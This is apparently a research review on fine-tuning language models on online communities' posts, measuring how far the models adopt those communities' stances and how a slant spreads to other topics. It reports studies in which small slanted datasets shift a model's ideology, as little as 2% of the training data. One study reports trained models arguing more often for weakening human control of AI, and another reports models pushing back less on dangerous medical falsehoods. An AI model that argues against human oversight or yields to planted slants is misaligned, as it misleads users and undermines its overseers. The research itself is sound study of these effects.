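$$L = -\sum_w q(w)\log p(w),$$

where $q(w)$ is how often the group writes word $w$ and $p(w)$ is the probability that the model gives it. On group B's posts, the loss starts at 1.68. It can't fall below 0.90, and it gets there only when the model's probabilities equal the group's frequencies. Each training step changes the score behind a word roughly in proportion to $q(w) - p(w)$, which for group B is +0.50 for "hoax", −0.30 for "crisis" and −0.20 for "topic". With enough training, a model that called climate change a hoax one time in ten does so six times in ten, although nobody labelled any post as climate denial.

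The loss depends only on which words appear, so "hoax" counts the same whether the writer believes climate change is a hoax or is quoting an opponent. Group A's 5% could come entirely from posts that repeat the claim to mock it.

Many papers report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. For group B, it would fall from 5.4 to 2.5. *Small edits, large models* (2026) trained a model on animal-welfare text, which lowered its perplexity on such text from 11.9 to 8.4 but hardly changed it on control text.

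Better prediction doesn't guarantee a stronger stance, though. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) fine-tuned two small models on sets of 100 passages about animal welfare. Most versions of Llama-3.2-1B became less favourable to animal welfare than before fine-tuning, while most versions of Mistral-7B stayed about the same or became slightly more favourable. In both models, hedged or concretely descriptive passages weakened the stance more than assertive or abstract ones did. A group's writing style can therefore affect how much of its opinion a model adopts.

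### CommunityLM

*CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first full method for questioning a community through a model trained on its posts. The researchers started with about a million active American Twitter users and inferred each person's party from the politicians they followed. They counted users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. They then trained one copy of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on 4.76 million tweets from Democrats and another copy on the same number from Republicans.

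Jiang and colleagues took their questions from the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of voters. The 3,080 adults surveyed in April 2020 had rated 16 public figures and 14 groups, such as labor unions and feminists, from 0 to 100. GPT-2 can't use a rating scale, so they turned each item into the start of a tweet, such as "Joe Biden is the", and had each model complete it 1,000 times. A sentiment classifier scored every completion as −1, 0 or 1, and they took the average as the community's stance. The training tweets all dated from before the survey, so the models couldn't have learned from reactions to it.

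The models' probabilities also show some disagreement within each party. After "Dr. Fauci is a", the Democratic model's most likely next word was "hero" (10.4%). The Republican model's most likely next words were "liar" (3.0%) and "joke" (2.7%), but "hero" came third (2.1%).

Jiang and colleagues tested the method by predicting which party's voters had rated each of the 30 items higher. The ranges below come from different wordings of the prompt or the search.

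| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always answering "Democrats" | 70% |
| Ordinary GPT-2, told to answer as a Democrat or a Republican | 72–77% |
| GPT-3, told the same | 83–93% |
| Average sentiment of real tweets that contain the name | 87–93% |
| GPT-2 trained on the tweets from scratch | 86–91% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on the tweets | 85–97% |

The best result, 97.3%, is about 29 items out of 30, and the best search of real tweets got 28 right. The researchers compared four prompts on the same 30 items, so the top score probably slightly overstates the method's accuracy. The task is also fairly easy, since it only requires predicting which party likes Joe Biden more, for example, and not by how much. Sentiment is a rough measure of stance, because an angry tweet in defence of labor unions would probably count against them.

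About 65% of the fine-tuned Republican model's completions and 70% of the Democratic model's appeared word for word in their training tweets. Jiang and colleagues had trained for ten passes over the data and recommend fewer to reduce this copying. The copied text can still reflect a community's stance, since its members wrote it. But because the models so often reproduced existing tweets, the test is weak evidence that they could answer questions their communities had never discussed.

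Both models rated Andrew Yang, a candidate in the 2020 Democratic primaries, very highly. Jiang and colleagues suspect that Twitter users aren't typical of either party. Yang also ranked first among Democrats and third among Republicans in the real tweets, which supports this explanation and shows that the models reflected their data accurately. The selection rule makes the sample even less representative by leaving out anyone who follows politicians from both parties.

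### Partisan news and Reddit

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two older models on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text. They built six collections of similar size, one of news articles and one of Reddit posts for each leaning, and filtered out posts that a classifier labeled hateful. Then they gave the models the Political Compass Test, whose social and economic scores run from −10 to 10. One of the models, RoBERTa, fills in blanks instead of continuing text, so the researchers had it complete "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree".

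Left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score six points, from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most changes were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on social issues and 0.90 on economic ones, and news moved it by 0.64 and 0.61. Röttger and colleagues' paraphrases moved GPT-3.5 further than these averages on the same test, so the small average changes could be noise, though the six-point change is less likely to be.

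Feng and colleagues worried that someone could build an extremely partisan model by training for longer on more text. In their test, neither more data nor more passes over it pushed RoBERTa to the ends of the scale. The loss function rewards a model for matching its training text, so training on posts from a community that calls climate change a hoax 60% of the time should not produce a model that does so 100% of the time. Someone who wanted an extreme model could still train it on only the extreme posts.

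They also split each collection at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Models trained on the later text mostly ended up further from the centre, so they seem to have picked up the growing polarization of American politics. The slant also affected hate-speech detection. Detectors built on the left-leaning versions were generally better at spotting attacks on Black and LGBTQ+ people, while those built on the right-leaning versions tended to be better at spotting attacks on white people and men.

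### From posts to questions and answers

A model trained on raw posts can write more posts, but it may not answer a survey question or follow instructions. Later methods therefore convert the posts into pairs of instructions and answers.

Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, collected 2.6 million tweets about dieting and body image. They used patterns of retweeting to find six communities, including one that promotes eating disorders and one that opposes them. For each community, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3 on up to 10,000 examples, each pairing one of 20 general instructions, such as "What would you tweet?", with a real tweet as the answer. They added the 52,000 general examples from Alpaca to keep the model able to follow other instructions, so at least five in six training examples had nothing to do with the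 community.

*Community-Cross-Instruct* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to write question-and-answer pairs for fine-tuning. The researchers took comments from five political and three diet forums on Reddit and sorted them by topic. For each topic, they gave GPT-4o 50 comments from each community and had it write open-ended questions, with an answer on behalf of every community. On taxing legal marijuana, for instance, r/Liberal's answer is that the money should fund public services and health programmes, and r/Conservative's is that high taxes would strengthen the black market. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to rely only on the comments, not on prior knowledge of the forums. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 on one community's answers at a time.

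This produces clean training data, but it may exaggerate the differences between communities. He and colleagues told GPT-4o to write questions that the communities would answer differently, so issues on which r/Liberal and r/Conservative agree tend to be left out. The data also contains only one answer per community to each question. If a third of r/Conservative's members wanted high marijuana taxes, their view might never appear in the data. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method can exclude minorities within a group.

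Another approach is to train on what members approve of as well as what they write. In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) built over a million preference pairs from votes in 187 Reddit forums. The preferred comment in each pair had at least twice as many upvotes as the other, despite being posted later and having less time to collect them. The researchers put the forum's name before every prompt and trained a model with DPO. Human judges preferred its answers to those of a model trained without the names, and its answers also scored better on automated measures. Giving the model the wrong forum name made its answers worse.

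Kumar and colleagues trained a model to predict votes on comments, and giving it the forum's name helped surprisingly little. In political forums, it picked the more popular of two comments 64.2% of the time with the name and 63.4% without it. Either people in different forums mostly like the same kinds of comments, or the posts already reveal which forum they come from.

### How researchers test fidelity

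Chu and colleagues tested whether their fine-tuned models resembled the communities by comparing them with a Llama-3 that had not been fine-tuned but saw 250 of a community's tweets in its prompt. Both kinds of model wrote tweets on 27 topics. The researchers discarded any generated tweet that closely matched a real one from the community, so the fine-tuned models couldn't score well by copying, as CommunityLM's could.

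| Test | Fine-tuned model | Untrained model with 250 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a classifier that guesses which community a tweet comes from | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Communities for which its tweets were closer in meaning to the real ones | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Pairs in which an expert found its tweet the better match | 248 of 300 | 52 of 300 |

The classifier scored 0.74 on real tweets, compared with about 0.17 for guessing. The fine-tuned models also came closer to the emotional tone and toxicity of most communities. The exception in the second row was the community interested in weight-loss drugs, where fine-tuning more than doubled the distance from the real tweets, from 0.90 to 1.99.

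Chu and colleagues then gave the fine-tuned models a questionnaire that clinicians use to screen people for eating disorders. On body-image concerns, the model of the community that promotes eating disorders scored 45.0, the keto-diet model 33.3, and the model of the community that opposes eating disorders 13.3. This order is plausible, but the scores can't be checked against members' own answers because no members filled in the questionnaire. The researchers had good ethical reasons not to screen people on Twitter, but as a result, the part of the study that comes closest to measuring beliefs is the least validated.

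Most of the other tests measure how well a model imitates a community's writing. The expert, for example, looked at slang, capitalization, recurring themes and coherence. A model could get all of these right and still misrepresent what the members believe.

Generated text that is easier to trace to a community can also be less realistic. In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) divided about 300,000 Reddit users into communities in five ways, such as by forum, by who replies to whom, or by similarity of writing. They trained one version of a small IBM model for each grouping, with the community identified in the prompt. When communities were forums, a classifier was best at identifying the source of the generated text (a score of 0.26, where guessing would give about 0.10), but the text was least like real Reddit comments (0.08 on a scale where 1 means indistinguishable).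 Grouping people by similarity of writing gave the opposite result, with scores of 0.13 for identification and 0.21 for realism.

We would expect this trade-off if the more recognizable models were caricatures, although Ghaffari and colleagues didn't test for caricature directly. The trade-off also makes the classifier result in Chu and colleagues' study harder to interpret, because a model that crammed a community's favourite phrases into every tweet would be very easy to identify. The comparison of meaning guards against this better, since that model's tweets would probably be further in meaning from the real ones.

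None of these tests can correct for who posts, so a model could match a community's available text perfectly and still misrepresent its members. People who rarely write contribute little to the training data. Ghaffari and colleagues kept only users with at least ten comments, which is sensible for profiling someone's writing but excludes people who mostly read. On a contested topic, moderators may also remove dissenting posts, and members who expect downvotes may not write them.

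### Telegram messages about climate change

The stance in a model's first answer may change during a conversation. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, tested this by fine-tuning models on messages from Telegram, a messaging app where some public channels express views far from the scientific consensus. They used GPT-4o-mini to rate how strongly about 30,000 messages agreed that climate change is an important issue to address, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). For each of the five opinion levels, they took the 725 messages closest to that level and fine-tuned a separate version of Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The training changed only 0.25% of the parameters, and the best versions came after less than two passes over the messages.

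The researchers then had pairs of models discuss climate change. Each model started with a short monologue expressing its assigned opinion, and the two exchanged three-sentence messages for five rounds. Between rounds, the researchers asked each model how much it agreed with the statement, without adding the question to the conversation.

Ordinary models rarely held on to an assigned opinion. Most pairs moved towards a shared position, which Brockers and colleagues call an attractor, and they usually got there after a single round. On climate change, the attractor was close to the scientific consensus. The main part of the equation that they fitted is

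$$\Delta x_i = \alpha\,(x_j - x_i) + \beta\,(b - x_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is a model's opinion, $x_j$ is its partner's opinion and $b$ is the attractor. The pull of the partner is $\alpha$ and the pull of the attractor is $\beta$. In the full equation, both pulls can also fade over time, and there are two other biases, including a tendency to agree with any statement.

Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.5, and that a model with an opinion of −2 (firm denial) talks to a neutral partner at 0. If the attractor is at +1.7, the model's opinion changes by 0.4 + 1.85 = 2.25 in one round, to 0.25. If fine-tuning has moved the attractor to −1, the opinion changes by only 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, to −1.1, which is still denial.

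Fine-tuning moved the attractors. Brockers and colleagues estimated a separate attractor for each starting opinion, and in the fine-tuned Mixtral these attractors rose steadily with the opinion it had been trained on. Its attractor for "strongly disagree" was negative, so the model stayed on the side of denial, which no other model in the comparison did. Mixtral without fine-tuning, given only a monologue, showed the same pattern much more weakly. In the remaining models, the starting opinion made no consistent difference to their final opinion.

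The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning on a few hundred messages can make a stance last longer than prompting does, at least over five rounds. It is weaker evidence about communities, because the researchers sorted the messages by opinion rather than by author. A real Telegram channel mixes firm denial with doubt and unrelated chat, and training on all of it might move the attractor less. A more persistent opinion also isn't necessarily more realistic. People sometimes change their minds when they argue, and Brockers and colleagues didn't compare their models with human discussions.

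### Fine-tuning compared with role prompts

The obvious alternative to fine-tuning is to tell an ordinary model to answer as a member of r/Conservative would. This takes almost no effort, and the model may already have been trained on a lot of text from that forum. He and colleagues compared the two approaches using multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had also written from the communities' comments. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for the five political forums. The last two columns cover topics that were not in the training data.

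| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3.1-8B, new topics | GPT-3.5, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown 300 relevant comments | 21.7 | 45.3 | 20.2 | 50.1 |
| Told which forum to imitate | 61.6 | 51.2 | 54.9 | 64.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.2 | 58.8 | 55.5 | 62.6 |
| Fine-tuned and told which forum to imitate | 63.0 | 60.5 | 60.9 | 66.5 |

Fine-tuning scored far higher than a prompt full of comments, but that prompt was a weak baseline because Llama often gave irrelevant answers to it and scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning was clearly better than a simple role prompt in one of four comparisons and about equal in the other three. Combining fine-tuning with the role prompt gave the highest average in all four, 1 to 9 points above the role prompt alone.

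Even this advantage may be overstated. GPT-4o wrote both the training answers and the test answers, so the fine-tuned models had practised reproducing its portrayal of each community. He and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and had people check some of the test answers. The political test was also small. It covered 41 topics, with at most five batches of comments per topic and two questions per batch, and 15% of the batches were held out for testing. Each forum therefore had at most about 60 test questions, so a three-point gap for one forum is about two questions.

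Role prompts need a group name that the model knows, and a cluster of people who retweet each other has no name. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) gave 17 models a written profile of a Reddit community and asked which of about four comments its members had liked best. The models were right 30% to 40% of the time and did worse on forums with few subscribers. Some were much better at recognizing a community. GPT-4o matched voting patterns to the right community 84% of the time but picked the favourite comment only 39% of the time. When Lin and Wei fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the communities' preferences, it predicted individual people's survey answers better than role prompts did.

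Role prompts may also capture a group's general mood without capturing its opinions on specific things. In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) had two Gemini models react to news about COVID-19 as members of 207 Reddit forums, and compared the results with real comments. Naming the forum brought the models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro, much closer to the forum's average attitude. But on individual news stories, the share of attitudes that Gemini 3.1 Pro got right rose only from 59% to 63%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's share fell from 63% to 62%. Wen and colleagues didn't test fine-tuned models, which could well have the same weakness.

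*Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* (Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues, 2025) compared how fine-tuning and prompting affect tone. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 on 16 Reddit forums and had 16 people rate replies to ten comments. With both fine-tuning and a prompt, the model's replies seemed slightly more human than the real ones (3.87 against 3.71 out of 5). The most provocative replies came from the model without fine-tuning when it was given a prompt, which would fit the idea that role prompts make models exaggerate. The sample is tiny, though, and the paper gives two incompatible descriptions of the training settings. The ratings also concern how credible and provocative a reply sounds. Since the researchers combined left-wing, right-wing and conspiracy forums in one training set, the results can't show whether the model took on any one group's beliefs.

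### Abortion and religion

There is little evidence on abortion and religion. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have fine-tuned a model specifically on the posts of abortion campaigners or of a religious community and then measured its stance. Abortion is one of the topics in He and colleagues' data, but they report scores by forum, not by topic. Pazzaglia and colleagues included r/TrueChristian but mixed it with 15 other forums. Brockers and colleagues had models discuss whether abortion should be legal and whether a moral person must believe in God, but they fine-tuned only on climate messages. According to *FaithfulBench* (2026), benchmarks on religion have mainly tested knowledge, with questions about scripture or religious law.

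A study of role prompts suggests that a good test of a model trained on a religious community's text would measure how the model's stated beliefs change, as well as what they are at the start. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), people became less confident in a religious belief when an expert they trusted called the way it works "a mystery". Models playing these people started with about the right level of confidence, but the expert's remark didn't lower it. A survey of initial beliefs alone would have made the imitation look successful. Nobody appears to have checked whether a model trained on believers' own posts would respond more like them.

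## How training on one topic moves stances on others

Several experiments have found that training a model on one topic can change its stances on others. For example, a company that trains a model to answer questions about tax policy may also change the model's stance on prisons, usually without intending or expecting to. Researchers who fine-tune a model on a community's posts, by contrast, want it to take on the members' views.

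*How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) found that training models on openly one-sided answers about one topic also moved their stances on others. GPT-4 wrote about 6,000 questions on six topics (crime and guns, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science), with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 answers with one slant on one topic, excluding questions that touched on the other five. GPT-4 then labelled the models' new answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1).

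Both models moved in the intended direction on most topics, including those they hadn't trained on. Training GPT-3.5 on right-leaning answers about race, for example, made it lean strongly to the right on science. A hundred examples were enough to shift stances across topics, and the effect persisted when slanted answers made up only 2% of the training data. The answers avoided party labels but took sides on race and immigration, so their political leaning was fairly obvious.

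### Two hundred answers about economics

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used much drier material. (This is not the Graham of Moral Foundations Theory.) They had Claude Opus 4 answer 200 technical economics questions from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced point of view, without mentioning parties, politicians or culture-war topics. On the best tax base, the right-leaning answer is to tax consumption because taxes on capital discourage investment. The left-leaning answer is to tax capital income and wealth because the rich own most wealth, and the balanced answer weighs efficiency against equity. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, then asked each copy about ten other subjects.

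They call the spread of a slant to other topics ideological generalisation. Its breadth is the range of topics on which the model's answers shift. On a scale $k$, such as left to right, the shift for one question $q$ is

$$\Delta_k(q) = S_k^{\text{after}}(q) - S_k^{\text{before}}(q),$$

where $S_k$ is the average score of several answers to the question, after or before the training. A GPT-4.1 judge gives the scores, from 0 (right) to 1 (left). A topic counts towards breadth if its average shift differs significantly from zero.

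| Topic | Score before training | Shift, right-leaning data | Shift, left-leaning data | Shift, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | 0.65 | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment | 0.63 | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Non-Western politics | 0.55 | −0.23 | +0.20 | −0.04 |
| Education | 0.59 | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| History before 1900 | 0.59 | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Personal relationships | 0.55 | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.03 |
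| Science and technology | 0.56 | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.04 |
| Health | 0.58 | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Moral questions | 0.55 | −0.15 | +0.16 | −0.03 |
| Cultural taste | 0.54 | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Control questions | 0.51 | −0.02 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

Every shift on the ten topics was significant. The control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly moved, so training didn't just push all scores in one direction.

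The balanced data also moved the model to the right. Adding the shifts to the starting scores puts the balanced model between 0.51 and 0.54 on all ten topics, with the largest shifts on the topics where GPT-4.1 leaned furthest left. Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with GPT-4.1's usual views, but the model may instead have learned to be balanced and carried that over to prisons and the environment. Relative to the balanced model, the left-leaning data had a larger average effect (0.25) than the right-leaning data (0.15).

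### Training compared with examples in the prompt

A model can also pick up a slant from a few examples in its prompt, with no training at all. Amplification is how much further fine-tuning goes:

$$A_k = \Delta_k^{\text{trained}} - \Delta_k^{\text{prompted}}.$$

Both shifts are averages over the questions on a topic. The prompted model is the original GPT-4.1 with five of the training questions and answers in its prompt, plus an instruction to keep the same perspective and values on all topics.

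On new economics questions, five examples produced most of the shift that training produced. The right-leaning examples moved the score by −0.21, compared with −0.26 for training, and the left-leaning examples moved it by +0.17, compared with +0.24. Nearly all the amplification was on the right-leaning side. On the ten other topics, the left-leaning examples produced over three quarters of the shift from training, but the right-leaning examples moved the average by only −0.01, compared with −0.20 for training, and on criminal justice they moved the model 0.11 to the left.

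Graham and colleagues recommend prompting with examples as an inexpensive way to preview the effects of fine-tuning. This would have worked well for the left-leaning answers, but it would have revealed almost none of the changes caused by training on the right-leaning ones. The comparison is uneven, since the prompt contained five answers, while the fine-tuned model was trained on 200, four times each. All 200 would have fit in GPT-4.1's prompt, and including them might narrow the gap between prompting and fine-tuning.

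Prompts also seem to add little once a model has been trained on an ideology. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) fine-tuned models to hold five positions from progressive left to conservative right, and found that naming the position in the prompt brought only minor improvements.

### Music, office advice and food safety

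Graham and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on 100 short answers about music, which is further from politics than economics is. In one version, the answers express a preference for country, and in the other, for pop, indie and hip-hop. Neither version mentions a party or a policy. Training on the country version moved stances on the ten topics by an average of −0.22, about as much as the right-leaning economics training did, and training on the other version moved them by +0.15. However, the answers convey values as well as musical taste. For example, one recommends songs for children with "lyrics that aren't filthy".

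A second pair of music datasets had less consistent effects. Training on the answers of a snobbish classical music lover moved the model to the right on personal relationships (−0.19) but slightly to the left on the environment (+0.08).

Fifty answers giving workplace advice with a focus on diversity moved the model left about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics did. Published explainers from think tanks had smaller effects, −0.07 for the right-leaning organisations and +0.11 for the left-leaning ones. These explainers are a weaker test of spread because they discuss policy openly. But people wrote them, so the effect doesn't require machine-written data.

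When the training topic was food safety, a judge scored answers from 0 (rigorous) to 1 (credulous). One dataset was factually accurate but written in the voice of a wellness magazine. Training on it moved answers toward credulous by 0.48 on health, 0.44 on religion and 0.53 on architecture. Answers to the control questions about hobbies also moved, by 0.27. Because the judge scores style of reasoning, a good part of the shift may be a change in tone.

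Another result is harder to explain as a change in tone. The researchers wrote 40 messages from users with dangerous false beliefs, many of them about medical treatment, and scored how firmly the model pushed back. The score fell from 0.74 to 0.58 after training on the accurate wellness answers. It fell to 0.10 after training on openly pseudoscientific ones, but that model also lost 16 points on a mathematics test, while all the others stayed within one point of GPT-4.1.

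### How well the results hold up

GPT-4.1 judged its own fine-tuned copies, so Graham and colleagues had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rescore the economics results. The shifts these models measured correlated with the original ones at 0.98 or higher. The researchers also used 159 forced-choice questions, which need no judge. GPT-4.1 picked the left-leaning option 70% of the time before training, 42% after training on the right-leaning economics, 59% after the balanced version and 86% after the left-leaning one. The right-leaning model was unusually sensitive to the order of the options. Reversing the order changed its majority choice on 40% of questions, compared with 18% before training.

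They also gave the models the Political Compass Test and the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting advice quiz. "Conversational" in the table means Claude had rewritten the economics answers in ChatGPT's usual style without changing their claims.

| Training data | Economic score (negative is left) | Social score (negative is libertarian) | Closest German party |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −8.38 | −8.10 | Greens |
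| Left-leaning economics | −10.00 | −9.49 | Die Linke (left) |
| Balanced economics | −3.50 | −5.74 | Greens |
| Right-leaning economics | −4.00 | −6.62 | Greens |
| Right-leaning economics, conversational | +1.38 | −5.95 | FDP (free-market liberal) |
| Country music | +3.38 | +6.10 | AfD (far right) |

On the compass, the balanced economics moved the model slightly further right than the right-leaning economics did, so that test gives no evidence that the slant mattered. The conversational version moved the model much further on the compass but had a smaller effect on written answers (−0.13, against −0.20 for the academic version), so the multiple-choice and free-text results again differed.

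A replication on Google's Gemma 3 raises the same doubt. Training on left-leaning economics moved the model by +0.09 and training on right-leaning economics moved it by −0.04, which the paper calls directionally consistent. But training on balanced economics moved it by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning economics did. Gemma's forced choices were still in the expected order. The evidence that a left-leaning slant spreads is solid in both models, but the evidence that a right-leaning slant spreads is strong only in GPT-4.1.

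### Learning to take a side at all

Chatbots often decline to give opinions, so training one on opinionated answers could change how readily it takes a side as well as which side it takes. Terry (2026) may have found an example in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*. He trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states, using just under 100 examples for each. He expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal.

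Neither model did so clearly. On nine political questions with answers from 0 to 9, the original model put over 95% of its probability on a single number for all but one question. Both trained models spread their probability much more widely, and in similar ways. They supported gun rights more than the original did, but they also supported abortion. When Terry asked the models to explain their most unusual ratings, some explanations supported the number, some contradicted it and some made no sense. He suggests that the models had learned to express opinions or become less coherent.

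Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, studied the habit of arguing by itself. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,000 truthful arguments for 56 harmless claims. They then had a simulated user doubt a claim, without instructing the model to persuade. The table shows how often the model's first reply argued for the claim anyway.

| Type of claim | Before training | After training |
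|---|---|---|
| Harmless opinion | 59% | 72% |
| Controversial issue | 78% | 77% |
| Conspiracy theory | 23% | 59% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful | 0% | 4% |

The measure ignores arguments against a claim, so it could have missed a change on controversial issues, where its result was flat. In one example, the claim is that abortion should be illegal in all circumstances, and the user disagrees. The original model mentions considerations on both sides, while the trained model disagrees with the user and argues that abortion should be reserved for extreme circumstances. The training data had taught the model to argue for the claim it was given, which here produced an anti-abortion stance even though the data hadn't taught it a position on abortion.

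Adding activation directions for persuasion or for traits such as sycophancy didn't reliably have this effect. Chang and colleagues tested only one model and one persuasion dataset.

A similar tendency to take sides probably contributes to the most extreme answers in the economics study. Graham and colleagues used leading questions to invite extreme right-wing or left-wing views. On the questions inviting left-wing views, the average extremity score rose from 0.11 to 0.31 after training on right-leaning economics, nearly as high as after training on left-leaning economics (0.37). A model that had only moved to the right shouldn't become more likely to endorse far-left ideas. But a tendency to take sides can't explain why the two economics datasets pushed ordinary answers in opposite directions.

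### An inferred author

One explanation for the opposite directions is that the model infers what kind of person wrote the training answers and then answers everything as that person would. We can write a model's answers as a mixture over kinds of author $a$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(a)\,p(y \mid x, a).$$

Suppose a model imitates only two kinds of authors. Conservatives favour longer prison sentences in 70% of their answers, and progressives in 20%. If the model starts by giving conservatives a weight of 0.3 and progressives 0.7, it favours longer sentences 35% of the time. Training on right-leaning economics makes conservative authors a better fit for the data. If the weights move to 0.9 and 0.1, the model favours longer sentences 65% of the time, even though no training example was about prisons.

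If this is right, the voice of the training answers should matter as well as their claims, and it does. Rewriting the economics answers in ChatGPT's style reduced the average shifts on other topics from −0.20 to −0.13 and from +0.20 to +0.16. Training on accurate food-safety advice written in a wellness voice made the model less likely to correct false beliefs.

The questionnaire results are also consistent with this. Training on conversational right-leaning economics produced a model closest to Germany's free-market liberals and still libertarian on social issues, whereas training on country music produced one closest to the far right and clearly authoritarian. These are two recognisable kinds of right-wing person, and movement along a single left-right scale couldn't produce both.

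Other results fit less well with the idea that training only selects an author the model already knows. When Graham and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that it was an economist who emphasised market efficiency, its tone changed strongly, but its opinions changed less coherently than with five examples. If the idea were right, describing the author should have worked better. Terry's result isn't a clear counterexample, because a team name alone is weak evidence of a person's politics.

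Training on economics even changed which physical directions the models chose. When asked which way to turn or stir, the right-leaning economics model chose options like "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" 54% of the time and the left-leaning model 42%, compared with 47% before training. An association between words could explain this result, though an author's politics can't. Graham and colleagues say the cause is still unknown. They propose looking for a direction in the model's activations that represents the inferred identity, to test whether the effect depends on it.

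### Neurons that several topics share

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the effect in individual neurons, the units whose activations are single numbers. They trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of a model on each of Chen and colleagues' six topics and scored every neuron $i$ by how differently it behaved in the two versions:

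$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{\text{right}}[j] - a_i^{\text{left}}[j]\right)^2},$$

where $a_i[j]$ is the neuron's activation at token $j$ and $N$ is the number of tokens. They kept the top 5% for each topic. Neurons on all six lists are "general political neurons" (about 4.35% of the total), and the rest of each list is specific to its topic (about 0.65%).

To test whether these neurons affect stances, the researchers patched their activations from a right-leaning model into the original model while it generated text. Patching the general neurons moved answers to the right across topics, while patching the topic-specific neurons mainly moved answers on their own topic. The pattern appeared in four models from the Llama and Qwen families.

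Their remedy, InhibitFT, prevents training from changing the weights of the general neurons. They measured the spread to other topics as the root mean square of the changes in stance there, on a scale from −1 to 1. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Right-leaning training topic | Ordinary fine-tuning | InhibitFT | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Race | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
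| Economy | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Immigration | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Science | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

The paper reports a 20% reduction, which seems to refer to the average drop of 0.21 on the scale. That drop is about a third of the original spread. The model still adopted the intended stance on the training topic.

The political neurons may be less specific to politics than their name suggests. We would also see the 87% overlap between the six lists if some neurons had large, variable activations that differed between any two fine-tuned models. Most of the political neurons are in the top layers, where activations tend to be larger. Freezing random neurons doesn't rule out this explanation. A better control would be to train two versions of the model on a non-political contrast, such as formal and casual writing, and check whether the same neurons are identified.

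Freezing more neurons also made the remedy less effective. Raising the threshold from 5% to 25% brought the spread from crime back up to 0.70, even though the larger set includes all the neurons in the smaller one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a less precise separation of the two types. But if the general neurons were the main route between topics, keeping them frozen should still have helped, so the effect can probably spread by other routes too.

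Shared neurons and an inferred author are compatible explanations. A model that infers an author has to represent that inference somewhere, and shared neurons would be a natural place.

### Opinions that go together in people

People who want lower taxes also tend to want tougher criminal sentences, at least in the United States. A model that has learned this correlation from human text might change its stance on both issues when it is trained on only one, even without representing any author. If so, how much a change on one issue spreads to another should depend more on how strongly people's opinions on the two are correlated than on how similar the subjects are.

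A check by Graham and colleagues provides a rough test of the correlation account. They gave the models questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys and measured how much closer the answers were to Democrats' than to Republicans'. The left-leaning and right-leaning economics models differed by 0.24 on guns in 2020, 0.14 on economic inequality and 0.07 on climate. Guns have little to do with economics, but opinions about them divide the parties sharply, so the gap on guns supports the correlation account. But the models differed by only 0.01 on race, which also divides the parties. The survey on race may contain questions that separate the two models poorly.

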